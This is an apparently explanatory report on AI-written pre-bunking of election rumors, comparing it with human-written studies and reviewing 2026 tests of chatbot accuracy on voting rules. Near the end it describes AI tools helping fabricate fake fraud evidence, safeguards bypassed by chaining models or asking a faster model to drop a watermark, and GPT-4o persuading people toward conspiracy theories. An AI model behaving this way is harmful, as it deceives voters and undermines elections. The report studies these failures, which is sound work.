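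None of these experiments shows whether a message that answers a voter's own doubts would work better against election rumors than a general article. *Just the Facts* tailored even its single message to the participant, while the election experiment used very little tailoring in either format. If tailoring helps, an election office may not need a long conversation. It could ask voters what worries them about the count and send each a single, well-sourced reply.

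## How does it compare with pre-bunking written by people?

People have written pre-bunking messages that worked about as well as the AI-written articles, and some raised confidence in elections rather than only limiting its decline. The comparison is rough because Linegar and colleagues did not test human-written articles, and other researchers tested human-written messages under different conditions.

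The closest counterpart is *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, in which political scientists Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in the United States and Brazil. They adapted their American pre-bunking articles from CISA's "Rumor vs. Reality" page, which also supplied the facts for the AI-written articles.

### Safeguards or surprising allies

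Between October 18 and November 7, 2022, just before the midterm elections, 3,772 Americans read one of three sets of short articles:

- Pre-bunking: an introduction warning about false rumors, then four articles on the safeguards for mail ballots, drop boxes, voting machines and voter rolls.
- Credible sources: an introduction and four articles about Republicans who had affirmed Joe Biden's victory in 2020, including judges, governors and Donald Trump's attorney general.
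- Control: articles on subjects such as cooking sauces and hiking.

The credible-source articles relied on people speaking against their party's interest. A Republican who distrusts Democrats and government agencies may still believe a Republican judge who threw out one of Trump's lawsuits.

Both approaches increased belief that Biden was the rightful winner in 2020. The share who said he definitely or probably was came to 71.8% in the control group, 75.4% after pre-bunking and 76.1% after the credible-source articles. Among Republicans, the shares were 32.5%, 38.5% and 43.8%. Pre-bunking also raised confidence in the 2020 and 2022 vote counts, although its articles were about the 2022 election and did not argue that Biden had won.

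In the AI experiment, confidence in the national count fell even among pre-bunked voters, but this doesn't show that the human-written articles work better, because the experiments were run differently. Every voter in the AI experiment had just read a Breitbart article, while Carey and colleagues, for ethical reasons, showed nobody an uncorrected rumor. Carey and colleagues also made participants answer a question about each article and reread it if they got the answer wrong, so people probably absorbed more than they would have by skimming.

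The content may matter too. The fact-check of Kari Lake's claims about Arizona, tested in a later survey of the same panel, failed to raise confidence in the vote count. It dealt with ballot printers in one county, while the pre-bunking articles explained how officials protect several parts of an election. The AI-written articles fall in between, since each refutes one rumor but also mentions general safeguards.

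The researchers surveyed the panel again in December 2022 and January 2023. The effects of the credible-source articles were mostly undetectable by then. One to two months after reading the pre-bunking articles, participants still thought fraud had been less common in 2020 than the control group did. They also thought fraud had decided fewer seats in the House of Representatives, but that difference had not been significant right after they read the articles. An effect that appears only later could easily be chance, so the evidence for lasting protection is mixed.

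### The experiment in Brazil

Carey and colleagues ran a similar test in Brazil. President Jair Bolsonaro had attacked the country's electronic voting machines before losing the 2022 election, and his supporters stormed the Congress building in January 2023. The following month, the researchers surveyed 2,949 Brazilians, who were more educated and affluent than the general population.

The pre-bunking articles used material from Brazil's Superior Electoral Court on software reviews, hacking, security at polling places, and audits. The credible-source articles quoted Bolsonaro's allies, including his eldest son, and a team of international observers. These were the results for two of the outcomes:

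| | Control group | Pre-bunking | Credible sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in the 2022 vote count | 56.6% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Believed false statements about elections | 29.4% | 23.6% | 27.3% |

Pre-bunking and the credible-source articles did about equally well on confidence, but pre-bunking did more to correct false beliefs. It also reduced estimates of how common fraud was, which the articles did not clearly do. This makes sense because a politician who concedes defeat gives people a reason to accept the result but doesn't explain how voting machines work.

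The University of Notre Dame, where Fogarty works, overstated these results when its Lucy Family Institute reported in *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that pre-bunking raises trust more effectively than traditional fact-checking. The experiments compared pre-bunking with one kind of correction, statements from credible sources, and the two performed similarly in the United States.

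### Does the forewarning help?

In both experiments, the pre-bunking articles began with a forewarning, as inoculation theory recommends. Carey and colleagues then tested whether the forewarning had any effect. In January 2023, they randomly assigned the 2,030 Americans still in their panel to read pre-bunking articles with the forewarning, the same articles without it, or unrelated articles.

Without the forewarning, pre-bunking had a significant effect on five of six measures of election confidence and beliefs about fraud. With it, pre-bunking had no significant effect on any of them. Both versions reduced belief in specific false statements:

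| | Control group | With forewarning | Without forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants who believed false statements | 19.5% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| Republicans who believed false statements | 41.3% | 24.4% | 19.7% |

The researchers conclude that the facts made the articles effective, which is well supported because the version without a forewarning worked at least as well. In Dartmouth's announcement, *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts*, co-author Brendan Nyhan also says pre-bunking works by teaching people new facts about how officials secure elections, although the subheading gives the credit to "warnings about false claims".

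The evidence that a forewarning does harm is weaker. When the researchers compared the two versions directly, they differed significantly on only one of the six measures, despite the contrast between "five out of six" and "none out of six". The share of people confident in the 2024 vote count was slightly higher with the forewarning (86.4%) than without it (85.5%). The clearest sign of harm was among Republicans, for whom the forewarning significantly weakened the effect on false beliefs, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

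Fogarty suggests that people warned about being misled "can become more skeptical of the message itself." Carey and colleagues add that many Republicans already consider fact-checkers biased, so a warning about misinformation may remind them of a source they distrust.

The test may also have understated the benefit of the forewarning, which is supposed to prepare people for an attack. No attack followed, so the test could not show whether the forewarning helped people resist a persuasive rumor. The articles without a forewarning also still displayed each rumor beside the facts. According to *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, seeing a counterargument raised and refuted can be enough to make people feel their position is under threat. Removing the explicit warning may therefore have left some of the psychological effect in place.

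Every AI-written article opens with a forewarning very similar to the one Carey and colleagues used. They told readers that "politically-motivated groups are using misleading tactics", and the AI-written articles begin by saying that politically motivated people often spread false information about elections. Everyone in the pre-bunked group read this opening, so Linegar and colleagues can't tell whether it helped, did nothing or made the articles less effective.

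The forewarning can't have done serious damage, because Republicans benefited about as much as Democrats. But Republicans believed the rumors most, and they might have changed their minds more without a warning that sounds like an accusation. Researchers could test this by deleting the two opening sentences from a random half of the articles and still showing everyone the rumor article afterwards.

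### Explaining a slow count

The AI-written article made no visible difference against the blue-shift rumor. Lockhart and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem, delayed vote counts, and reported that delays made American voters more distrustful but that a pre-bunking message counteracted the distrust. Linegar and colleagues cite their study as an example of recent inoculation research on elections.

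Officials need longer to process mail ballots, which is often the innocent cause of both a delay and a blue shift. So the topic itself probably doesn't prevent pre-bunking from working. Explaining a delay has one advantage over refuting a rumor, because officials can usually predict the delay and tell voters about it before anyone makes an accusation.

### Videos in Europe

Pre-bunking videos about manipulation in general are less similar to the AI-written articles, but researchers have tested them on far more people. Biddlestone and colleagues showed their 50-second videos to people in the autumn of 2024, about three months after the European elections. Participants then judged short statements and headlines, some manipulative and some ordinary. One manipulative item told readers not to trust an economist on inflation because the economist had been fined for reckless driving. Its ordinary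 counterpart said that economists were explaining how recessions occur.

The videos improved people's ability to rate manipulative items as more manipulative than ordinary ones by only 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. They improved people's ability to name the tactic, or to say that there was none, by 0.20 to 0.38. Naming a tactic that a video has just explained is easier, and it is less useful if the viewer doesn't also become harder to mislead.

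When the researchers analyzed each country's survey separately, they found better ratings in Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland, but not in the other seven countries. Some national samples had only about 550 people, too few to reliably detect effects this small.

### A field study on Instagram

People in an experiment watch a video because researchers ask them to, but social media users can scroll past it. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a 19-second video as an Instagram advertisement in February 2025. It reached 375,597 UK users aged 18 to 34. The video warned about emotional manipulation, using an invented headline that linked yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer".

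Between one and ten days later, the researchers placed a quiz in users' feeds. It showed a made-up headline and asked whether the headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of 403 people who had watched the video, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of 403 people who had not. The difference was 21.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.6 to 28.0). Five months later, the researchers polled the two groups again, probably reaching mostly different individuals, and the difference was 22.2 points.

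An effect that lasts five months would be remarkable, given how quickly the AI-written articles and most other messages wore off. But the experiment wasn't truly randomized, because Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign users at random. The researchers instead put people born in April, July or October in the control group, which is a sensible substitute. The bigger problem is that they quizzed only people who had watched at least half of the video, which was 45,285 users, or 12% of those it reached.

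Someone who watches an advertisement about manipulation instead of scrolling past it may already know or care more about the subject, and the control group included people who would have scrolled past. This difference between the groups would still be there five months later, so it could explain part of both results. Fewer than 1% of people in either group answered the first quiz, which had a single question with two possible answers.

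In a related study on Twitter/X, *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) targeted 967,640 users with either a video about emotional manipulation or a control video, then looked at what they shared and engaged with. They found no clear effect. They attribute this mainly to the platform's imprecise matching of advertisements to users, because only about 7.5% of the people they targeted saw a video. This problem makes such studies difficult, and it means the result is weak evidence about the video itself. An election office that buys advertisements could also fail to reach most of the people it targets.

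### Why the numbers don't line up

These are the immediate results of the main studies, each compared with its own control group:

| Study | What people read or watched | Outcome | Difference from control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linegar and colleagues, US | AI-written article, then a rumor article | Leaned toward believing the rumor | −5.5 percentage points |
| Carey and colleagues, US, 2022 | Articles on election safeguards | Said Biden was the rightful winner in 2020 | +3.6 percentage points |
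| Carey and colleagues, Brazil, 2023 | Articles on election safeguards | Confident in the 2022 vote count | +6.8 percentage points |
| Carey and colleagues, US, 2023 | Articles without a forewarning | Believed false statements about elections | −8.9 percentage points |
| Biddlestone and colleagues, 12 EU countries | 50-second video on a manipulation tactic | Rated manipulative items as more manipulative than ordinary ones | +0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations |
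| van der Linden and colleagues, UK | 19-second video on emotional manipulation | Identified fearmongering in a headline | +21.4 percentage points |

The Instagram video was not necessarily four times as effective as the AI-written articles, because the two studies gave people different tasks. The video's viewers had to recognize a technique they had recently learned about, while the voters who read the articles had to reject a political claim that many of them already believed. Converting the results to standard deviations wouldn't help much, because one task could still be harder than the other.

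The fairest comparison is between the AI-written articles and the 2023 American experiment, since both teams asked whether people believed false claims about elections. The human-written articles look somewhat better, and the gap is wider among Republicans, whose belief was 21.6 points lower than in the control group, compared with 8.1 points lower for the AI-written articles. But Carey and colleagues asked about specific claims that their articles had just corrected, while the rumors in the AI experiment were broad, such as the claim that fraud had been large enough to swing elections. Their participants also hadn't read Breitbart between reading the articles and answering the questions. Either difference could account for the whole gap.

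### Better judgment or more suspicion?

Some psychologists doubt that inoculation improves people's judgment at all. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that people can catch more false stories by getting better at telling true from false, but they can also do it by simply calling more stories false, which leads them to reject true ones too.

Suppose someone reads 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and a warning makes them 20 percentage points more likely to call any story false. On average, they will catch one more false story (5 × 0.2) and wrongly reject 19 more true ones (95 × 0.2). The warning would look successful in a study that tested people only on false stories.

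Signal detection theory separates discrimination, the ability to tell true items from false ones, from response bias, the tendency to give one answer regardless of the item. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) used the theory in *Re-examining the bad news game* to study Bad News, a game in which players spread fake news to win followers. Two of them had already reanalyzed earlier experiments with the game and found that, in all but two cases, playing it made people more inclined to call news false but no better at telling true from false.

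One of the exceptions was a study of 1,002 people in India, who did become better at it. However, everyone in that study judged one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and varied which set came first. Both the improvement and the increase in suspicion disappeared, though a sample of 150 could have missed a small effect of either kind.

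Defenders of inoculation have answered with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) applied the same theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable information, without making them more suspicious or more gullible overall. In an earlier meta-analysis, cited by Biddlestone and colleagues, this ability improved by 0.20 standard deviations.

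This is strong evidence against the claim that inoculation only breeds distrust, but Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended group of researchers. If those researchers tended to use fake headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, for example, participants might learn to spot those signs without becoming better at judging real news. More experiments of the same kind wouldn't fix that. Van der Linden is an author of this meta-analysis too.

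Stafford also wrongly counts Hoes, Aitken, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, as independent support for the critics. According to *From emergence to amplification*, Hoes and colleagues studied fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. They didn't test inoculation, though their finding is a reason to check for unwanted suspicion after any intervention.

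The large European video study found mixed evidence on whether pre-bunking makes people suspicious of ordinary content. The videos did not make people rate ordinary items as more manipulative, and they made people slightly more willing to share ordinary content. But when participants had to name the tactic in each item, those who had watched the videos more often found one in items that contained none (by 0.09 to 0.24 standard deviations). Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar answer options may have confused people. The Instagram study can't help settle this because its quiz had no ordinary headline, so a viewer who had become suspicious of everything would have done just as well.

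### True facts in the AI experiment

This dispute is mostly about games and videos that teach general tactics. An article that refutes one rumor with facts gives readers less reason to distrust everything they read, although the AI-written articles end with general advice about suspicious language.

Linegar and colleagues report that the AI-written pre-bunking increased voters' confidence in true election facts, and that the increase was still present at follow-up. This is some evidence that the articles didn't make voters suspicious of every claim about elections, which should have lowered belief in true statements along with belief in the rumors. Carey and colleagues found the same pattern in Brazil and in their 2023 American experiment, where pre-bunked people became more likely to accept true statements and to reject false ones.

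These results make general suspicion unlikely, but people may instead have become more trusting of election officials. That would lead them to reject rumors of fraud and accept reassuring facts without getting any better at judging evidence. To rule this out, researchers would have to include true statements that reflect badly on an election, such as that a Michigan county at first reported the wrong winner in 2020, or that some voting machines print bar codes that voters can't read. A pre-bunking article that worked well would leave people at least as willing to believe those statements as before.

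### What AI adds

AI's advantage over human writers is speed and low cost. None of these comparisons suggests that its messages are more effective. Carey and colleagues got good results by adapting plain government text, with no invented news story and, in the most successful version, no forewarning.

How much work AI saves depends on the rumor. Officials have already written good answers to old claims about drop boxes or voter rolls, and adapting them takes little work with or without AI. AI saves more work when a new rumor appears days before an election and nobody has written anything about it.

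Writing is also only part of the cost. The Instagram campaign paid $8.25 for every thousand times its video appeared on a screen, so its roughly 889,000 appearances cost about $7,300, or 16 cents for each person who watched at least half of the video. That is cheap for political advertising, but an office would have to pay it whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

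## Does AI get election facts right, and can it spread rumors as well?

Linegar and colleagues measured whether the AI-written articles changed voters' beliefs, but not whether the articles were accurate. Even the expert-reviewed article contains an arithmetic error. In 2026 tests, chatbots nearly always rejected well-known election conspiracy theories but were much less reliable on the details of voting rules. AI tools also produced convincing fake evidence of election fraud, and in one experiment, a chatbot was as good at spreading conspiracy beliefs as at reducing them.

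### Mistakes in the pre-bunking articles

The arithmetic error is in the voter-fraud article's account of the Cyber Ninjas recount, which found 99 more votes for Joe Biden and 261 fewer for Donald Trump. The article gives these changes as 0.0017% of the county's 2.1 million ballots, but the correct figure is ten times larger:

99 + 261 = 360

360 ÷ 2,100,000 = 0.00017 = 0.017%

A change of 0.0017% would be only about 36 votes. Linegar and colleagues reprinted the article in the 2025 revision of their preprint without correcting the figure.

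The error doesn't affect the argument. Both changes favored Biden, so the recount widened his lead by 360 votes, and 0.017% is still tiny. But a skeptical reader who follows the article's advice to distrust alarming claims and look for verification can do the division and find that the article understated the discrepancy by a factor of ten. Someone promoting the rumor could post that one line and ignore the rest.

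The expert reviewers may have read for clarity and tone, and evidently nobody redid the division. A current AI model would be much less likely to make this mistake than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in 2024, but an election office should still have someone check every number.

Two of the AI-only articles contain questionable claims that checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal. The hacking article lists mismatches with exit polls and pre-election surveys among the signs that large-scale manipulation would leave. But polls often miss by several points in honest elections, so a reader who accepts this argument could take the next polling error as evidence of fraud and a new reason to believe the rumor.

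The blue-shift article states without qualification that representatives of both major parties observe the count. Voters then read a Breitbart article in which Hans von Spakovsky alleges that Detroit chased out legally appointed poll watchers. Anyone who believed him had reason to think the pre-bunking article was wrong. It would have been safer to write that parties can usually send observers, and that an observer's absence doesn't make a count fraudulent. The conflict between the two articles may be one reason the pre-bunking made no visible difference, though the experiment can't confirm it.

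### Rejecting a conspiracy theory

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested six popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Its researchers posed as believers in election conspiracy theories, drawing on the biographies and social media posts of real election deniers. They asked about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud, noncitizen voting and similar claims. All six declined to endorse the claims, even when questioned repeatedly, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

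Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, expected worse because chatbots tend to agree with users. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the chatbots often praised the user's patriotism and sympathized with their suspicions, but still presented facts against the theory.

The details were less reliable. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. When the researchers asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude correctly explained why this was implausible. But it added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. The blue-shift article contained a similar mistake.

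About a third of the responses had broken links or misleading citations. Norden says many of the broken links led to pages that the Trump administration had taken down, including some from CISA, the agency that supplied the facts for the pre-bunking articles.

Norden also worries about agencies such as CISA publishing false information, which is harder to notice than a missing page, and doesn't know how chatbots would handle it. The pre-bunking prompt is vulnerable to this too, since the model would probably repeat an agency's errors in a confident refutation.

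For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard, which rates news sources, and found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against falsehoods spread by foreign governments. The AI summaries above search results did less well, but still pushed back most of the time.

### Getting a local deadline right

AI can reject a famous conspiracy theory relatively easily because journalists and officials have refuted it many times. A voter's question about a deadline is harder to answer correctly because the date may differ from state to state and may have changed since the last election.

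In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, tested whether AI models get election facts right and whether they spread rumors. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 responses from six models about ten states. For each state, they asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims, in both English and Spanish.

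In English, the models refuted 91% of the misleading claims and affirmed only about 1%. On the ordinary questions, 71% of their English answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were simply wrong. Some of the mistakes could have cost people their votes:

| State | A common chatbot error | The rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Voters have five business days after Election Day to fix a signature problem on a mail ballot | They have five calendar days |
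| Pennsylvania | Officials can reject a mail ballot just because the date on the envelope is missing or wrong | A 2025 court ruling prevents this |
| Minnesota | The witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or over can be a witness |

Election Day was Tuesday, November 3. An Arizona voter who relied on the old rule would have thought the deadline was Tuesday, November 10, but it was Sunday, November 8.

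OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, while the other four models ranged from 61% to 66%. The average for all six fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left out details a voter would need.

Choosing a better model doesn't always help. In Ohio, the most accurate model answered 83% of the questions fully and correctly and the least accurate only 30%. In Arizona, no model did better than 70%, and all but Gemini gave the old signature deadline. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that the current rule was hard to find online. An election office could fix that by updating its website, which would also help voters.

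The researchers asked each question only once per model and language. They chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, so the average error rate across the country is probably lower. But states with changing rules are where an office is most likely to need a new pre-bunking article.

The models were also weaker on claims that fact-checkers had covered less. Only xAI's Grok refuted a misleading claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's mail ballots) in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their encouraging results may not extend to new or very local rumors.

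### Why the error rates differ

Other tests in 2026 found error rates from zero to more than a third. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reported the lowest rate, after testing ChatGPT and Google's AI search results on common questions about registration, election dates, mail voting and candidates. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 responses.

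This is real progress, but the comparison slightly overstates it. The first round covered six states and the second only three. During the second round, Google also began replacing many of its written answers with lists of links, including all 79 responses in one test condition. These lists leave little room for factual errors, but they also don't answer the voter's question.

Accurate answers can also leave out a lot. ChatGPT gave incomplete lists in 88.9% of its responses about who was running for governor, and it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of all responses.

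A test in October 2026, closer to the midterms, was less encouraging. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes NPR's reporting, describes a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Of their answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead voters, such as by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four, and ChatGPT on one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

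The highest of these rates comes from questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots contained at least one factual error. A long answer about a political controversy has more claims to get wrong than an answer that gives a registration deadline, so these percentages don't show whether chatbots improved or got worse during the year.

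WAMC's *‘Bull$@#%’* (2026) covers a study that a University of Massachusetts Amherst researcher co-wrote on AI-produced misinformation about the 2024 election. The study's findings concern AI from two years ago, so the 2026 tests are a better guide to what a voter would get now.

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the pre-bunking experiments also used. Answers drifted gradually and sometimes shifted abruptly, and not every shift coincided with an announced update. Most of the changes were mild, but a prompt that produced good articles in August might produce somewhat different ones in October, so an office that reuses a prompt can't rely on having checked it once.

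These error rates don't apply directly to the pre-bunking articles, because the chatbots mostly had to find their own facts, while Linegar and colleagues gave their model a page of official information. That should prevent many errors about rules and deadlines if the page is current, but the model can still add a bad argument, as it did about exit polls.

### Fake evidence of fraud

AI that can write a pre-bunking article can also write a rumor. Such an article presents a weakened version of the rumor along with a refutation, so someone who wants only the rumor can delete the refutation.

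Brennan Center researchers asked major chatbots how to make fake evidence of election fraud convincing, and all of them helped. The researchers then asked for a hundred prompts that anyone could paste into an image generator. Most of the chatbots refused, but Grok wrote the prompts, noting that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity.

Every image, video or audio tool the researchers tested produced some convincing fakes. These included a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and scenes of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and of a raid on a voter registration drive. Norden says the tools sometimes added persuasive details nobody had asked for, such as government seals and the names of real officials.

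Some of the safeguards were easy to get around. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a watermark labeling it fictional, and refused to remove the watermark. A faster version removed it on request. When the researchers asked a tool from the video company Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew ordinary mail instead. They uploaded the picture to Gemini, which added the ballots.

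The researchers repeated the image tests in October, a few weeks before the midterms. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, report that only OpenAI, among the companies behind the six image generators, had made real safety improvements. Its ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

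Most chatbots also failed to recognize AI-generated images, including ones they had made themselves, and some claimed the picture showed a real event or made up a photographer. A California law that took effect on August 2 requires companies to embed information about an image's origin, but one company's tool may not be able to read another's label. Norden says Gemini improved after that date because it began checking for this information and gave more cautious answers.

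A voter who asks a chatbot whether mail ballots are safe will probably get a sound answer, but one who uploads a fake photo of ballot stuffing may be told that it is real. A convincing picture is harder to refute than the stories most pre-bunking articles deal with, because someone first has to establish where it came from.

The Brennan Center tested what the tools would produce, but not whether voters would believe it. People have already circulated AI-written fakes, however. Ahmed describes an Iranian operation, which OpenAI reported in October, that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write news stories under their names. The operatives tried to place almost 100 stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them.

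### Persuading people of false claims

Researchers who found that conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories have also tested whether such conversations can increase it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, a preprint from January 2026, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and others had 2,724 Americans discuss with GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory.

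With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o was as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. The standard version produced very similar results, so OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent this. Participants also rated the AI more positively when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one.

A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. An AI company could build that instruction into its product, but someone spreading rumors could switch to a model without it.

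Making an AI more persuasive can also make it less accurate, even when nobody is trying to deceive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested AI on nearly 77,000 British adults, found that training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. Refining a pre-bunking prompt by keeping whichever version changes the most minds could therefore make its claims less accurate.

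Even a strict accuracy rule wouldn't stop every misleading message, because an AI could write many reports like Breitbart's on New Jersey's voter rolls without inventing any numbers.

### Does cheap writing help the truth or the rumor?

Sinclair hopes AI can make reliable information as easy to produce as fiction. The obvious objection is that a correction has to be true, and AI has made writing much easier than checking facts.

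Suppose a person takes two hours to write either a rumor or a correction, and another three to check the correction. The correction then takes five hours in total, 2.5 times as long as the rumor. If AI reduces the writing to one minute, it saves both writers the same amount of time, but the correction now takes three hours and one minute, 181 times as long as the rumor.

AI can also help check claims, by finding a statute or redoing a sum. But if a rumor says a box of ballots is missing, someone may have to go to the county's warehouse and look for it. A wrong number also does more harm in an official's correction than in a rumor, because it gives people a reason to dismiss the correction, while the rumor can still spread.

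Officials don't need a correction for every rumor, because many never reach a large audience and one explanation can answer many of those that do. For example, a checked explanation of how placeholder birth dates work can answer similar stories in other states that use them. Norden expects false claims about elections to keep returning to the same few themes, such as untrustworthy mail ballots or new ballots appearing after the polls close. Chatbots already reject such claims when people ask about them, without an official having to write anything.

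Easily produced corrections can therefore probably keep up with familiar rumors, as long as someone keeps the facts behind them up to date. Rumors have a much bigger advantage when they make a new claim about a particular place just before an election, especially with a realistic picture. Fast pre-bunking would be most valuable against these new rumors, but the August 2024 experiment used only old ones.

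## Could this protect voters in a real election?

AI-written pre-bunking could probably protect some voters for a short time, but only if an election office can get it to them. The experiments left out most of the work that would take. Linegar and colleagues chose the rumors, took their facts from a federal web page, and gave the article to people who had agreed to take a survey. During a campaign, an office would have to notice a new rumor, establish the facts, write and approve a reply, publish it, and get voters to read it before they hear the rumor. In the paper on their second experiment, Linegar and colleagues call the method a "risk-mitigation tool rather than a standalone cure."

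### Spotting the rumor

To pre-bunk a new rumor, an election office has to hear about it before most voters do. In recent elections, officials had worked closely with researchers who tracked rumors, but Bond (2023) reported in *Why the fight to counter false election claims may be harder* that this cooperation was fading under pressure from conservatives. Federal help has shrunk too. In September 2025, CISA told California that it would leave a task force supporting county election offices, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025).

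An election office can still learn about rumors from the calls and emails it receives, but by then some voters have already heard them. The office would be correcting those voters and pre-bunking the rest, without knowing how many are in each group.

A late response can still help, since refuting a claim afterwards worked about as well as pre-bunking in the experiments that compared the two. But speed still matters. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* that a delayed correction gives people time to build the false claim into their understanding of events, which can strengthen their belief in it.

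Social media companies could probably spot a spreading rumor sooner than a county. Linegar and colleagues suggest that these companies work with academics and government agencies to pre-bunk rumors before an election. Such cooperation looks less likely than it did in 2024. Value the Markets' *US cyber agency's future role in elections remains murky* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has since announced plans to dismantle the company's fact-checking program.

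### What happened to the federal facts?

The CISA page that supplied the facts for the pre-bunking articles began as "Rumor Control" during the 2020 election. CISA used it to rebut claims of widespread fraud, including some that Donald Trump was promoting. According to Michigan Public (2025), Trump fired the agency's director, Chris Krebs, partly because of these public contradictions.

The Trump administration later removed the page, as reported in Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab*. The exact date is unclear, but Linegar and colleagues cite an archived copy from January 7, 2025, and the page was gone by the time they revised their preprint that June.

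The administration doesn't appear to have given a public reason, but the removal fits its other decisions. Trump signed an executive order on "ending federal censorship" on his first day back in office, and CyberScoop reported that CISA put employees who worked on misinformation on leave.

The cuts went well beyond misinformation work. The administration cut about 1,000 employees from CISA and $10 million from two cybersecurity programs, one of which helped state and local election officials, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026). In 2024, CISA ran an Election Day war room to exchange information with state and local officials, and updated reporters every few hours. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, the New York Times reported that the agency would be largely absent this time, as quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats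 From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

Election offices can get general facts elsewhere, and Carey and colleagues suggest the National Association of State Election Directors and the National Conference of State Legislatures. The New Jersey State Library keeps a copy of the old page, but nobody is updating it.

CISA's page, *Election Security Rumor vs. Reality*, would have been little help with a local rumor anyway. The agency wrote that the page was "not intended to address jurisdiction-specific claims," so an election office would still need its own records.

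States have also had to replace some of CISA's security work, which leaves them less money for reaching voters. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private companies to test its systems for weaknesses, and West Virginia hired an election security adviser who was leaving CISA. Hendrix reported that state election administrators at a summer 2026 meeting broadly agreed they had filled the gaps and were ready for the midterms.

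### Can voters still rely on federal sources?

Stephan Lewandowsky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, told Scientific American that the federal government can no longer count as a good-faith player in ensuring fair elections, because the Trump administration has embraced false claims about the 2020 election. He thinks this makes even the most scientific pre-bunking less useful for stabilizing democracy. Lewandowsky has written about inoculation theory with van der Linden, so he isn't objecting to the method itself.

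Later reporting gives his objection more weight. In *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency*, Mannix (2026) cites two former administration officials who said that, a few months into Trump's second term, political appointees asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and report back so that they could give the findings to the White House. They also told CISA not to alert the manufacturer to any flaws. Staff replied that this was impossible, and the appointees eventually stopped asking. One of the former officials feared that the White House could use the findings to invalidate results it disliked.

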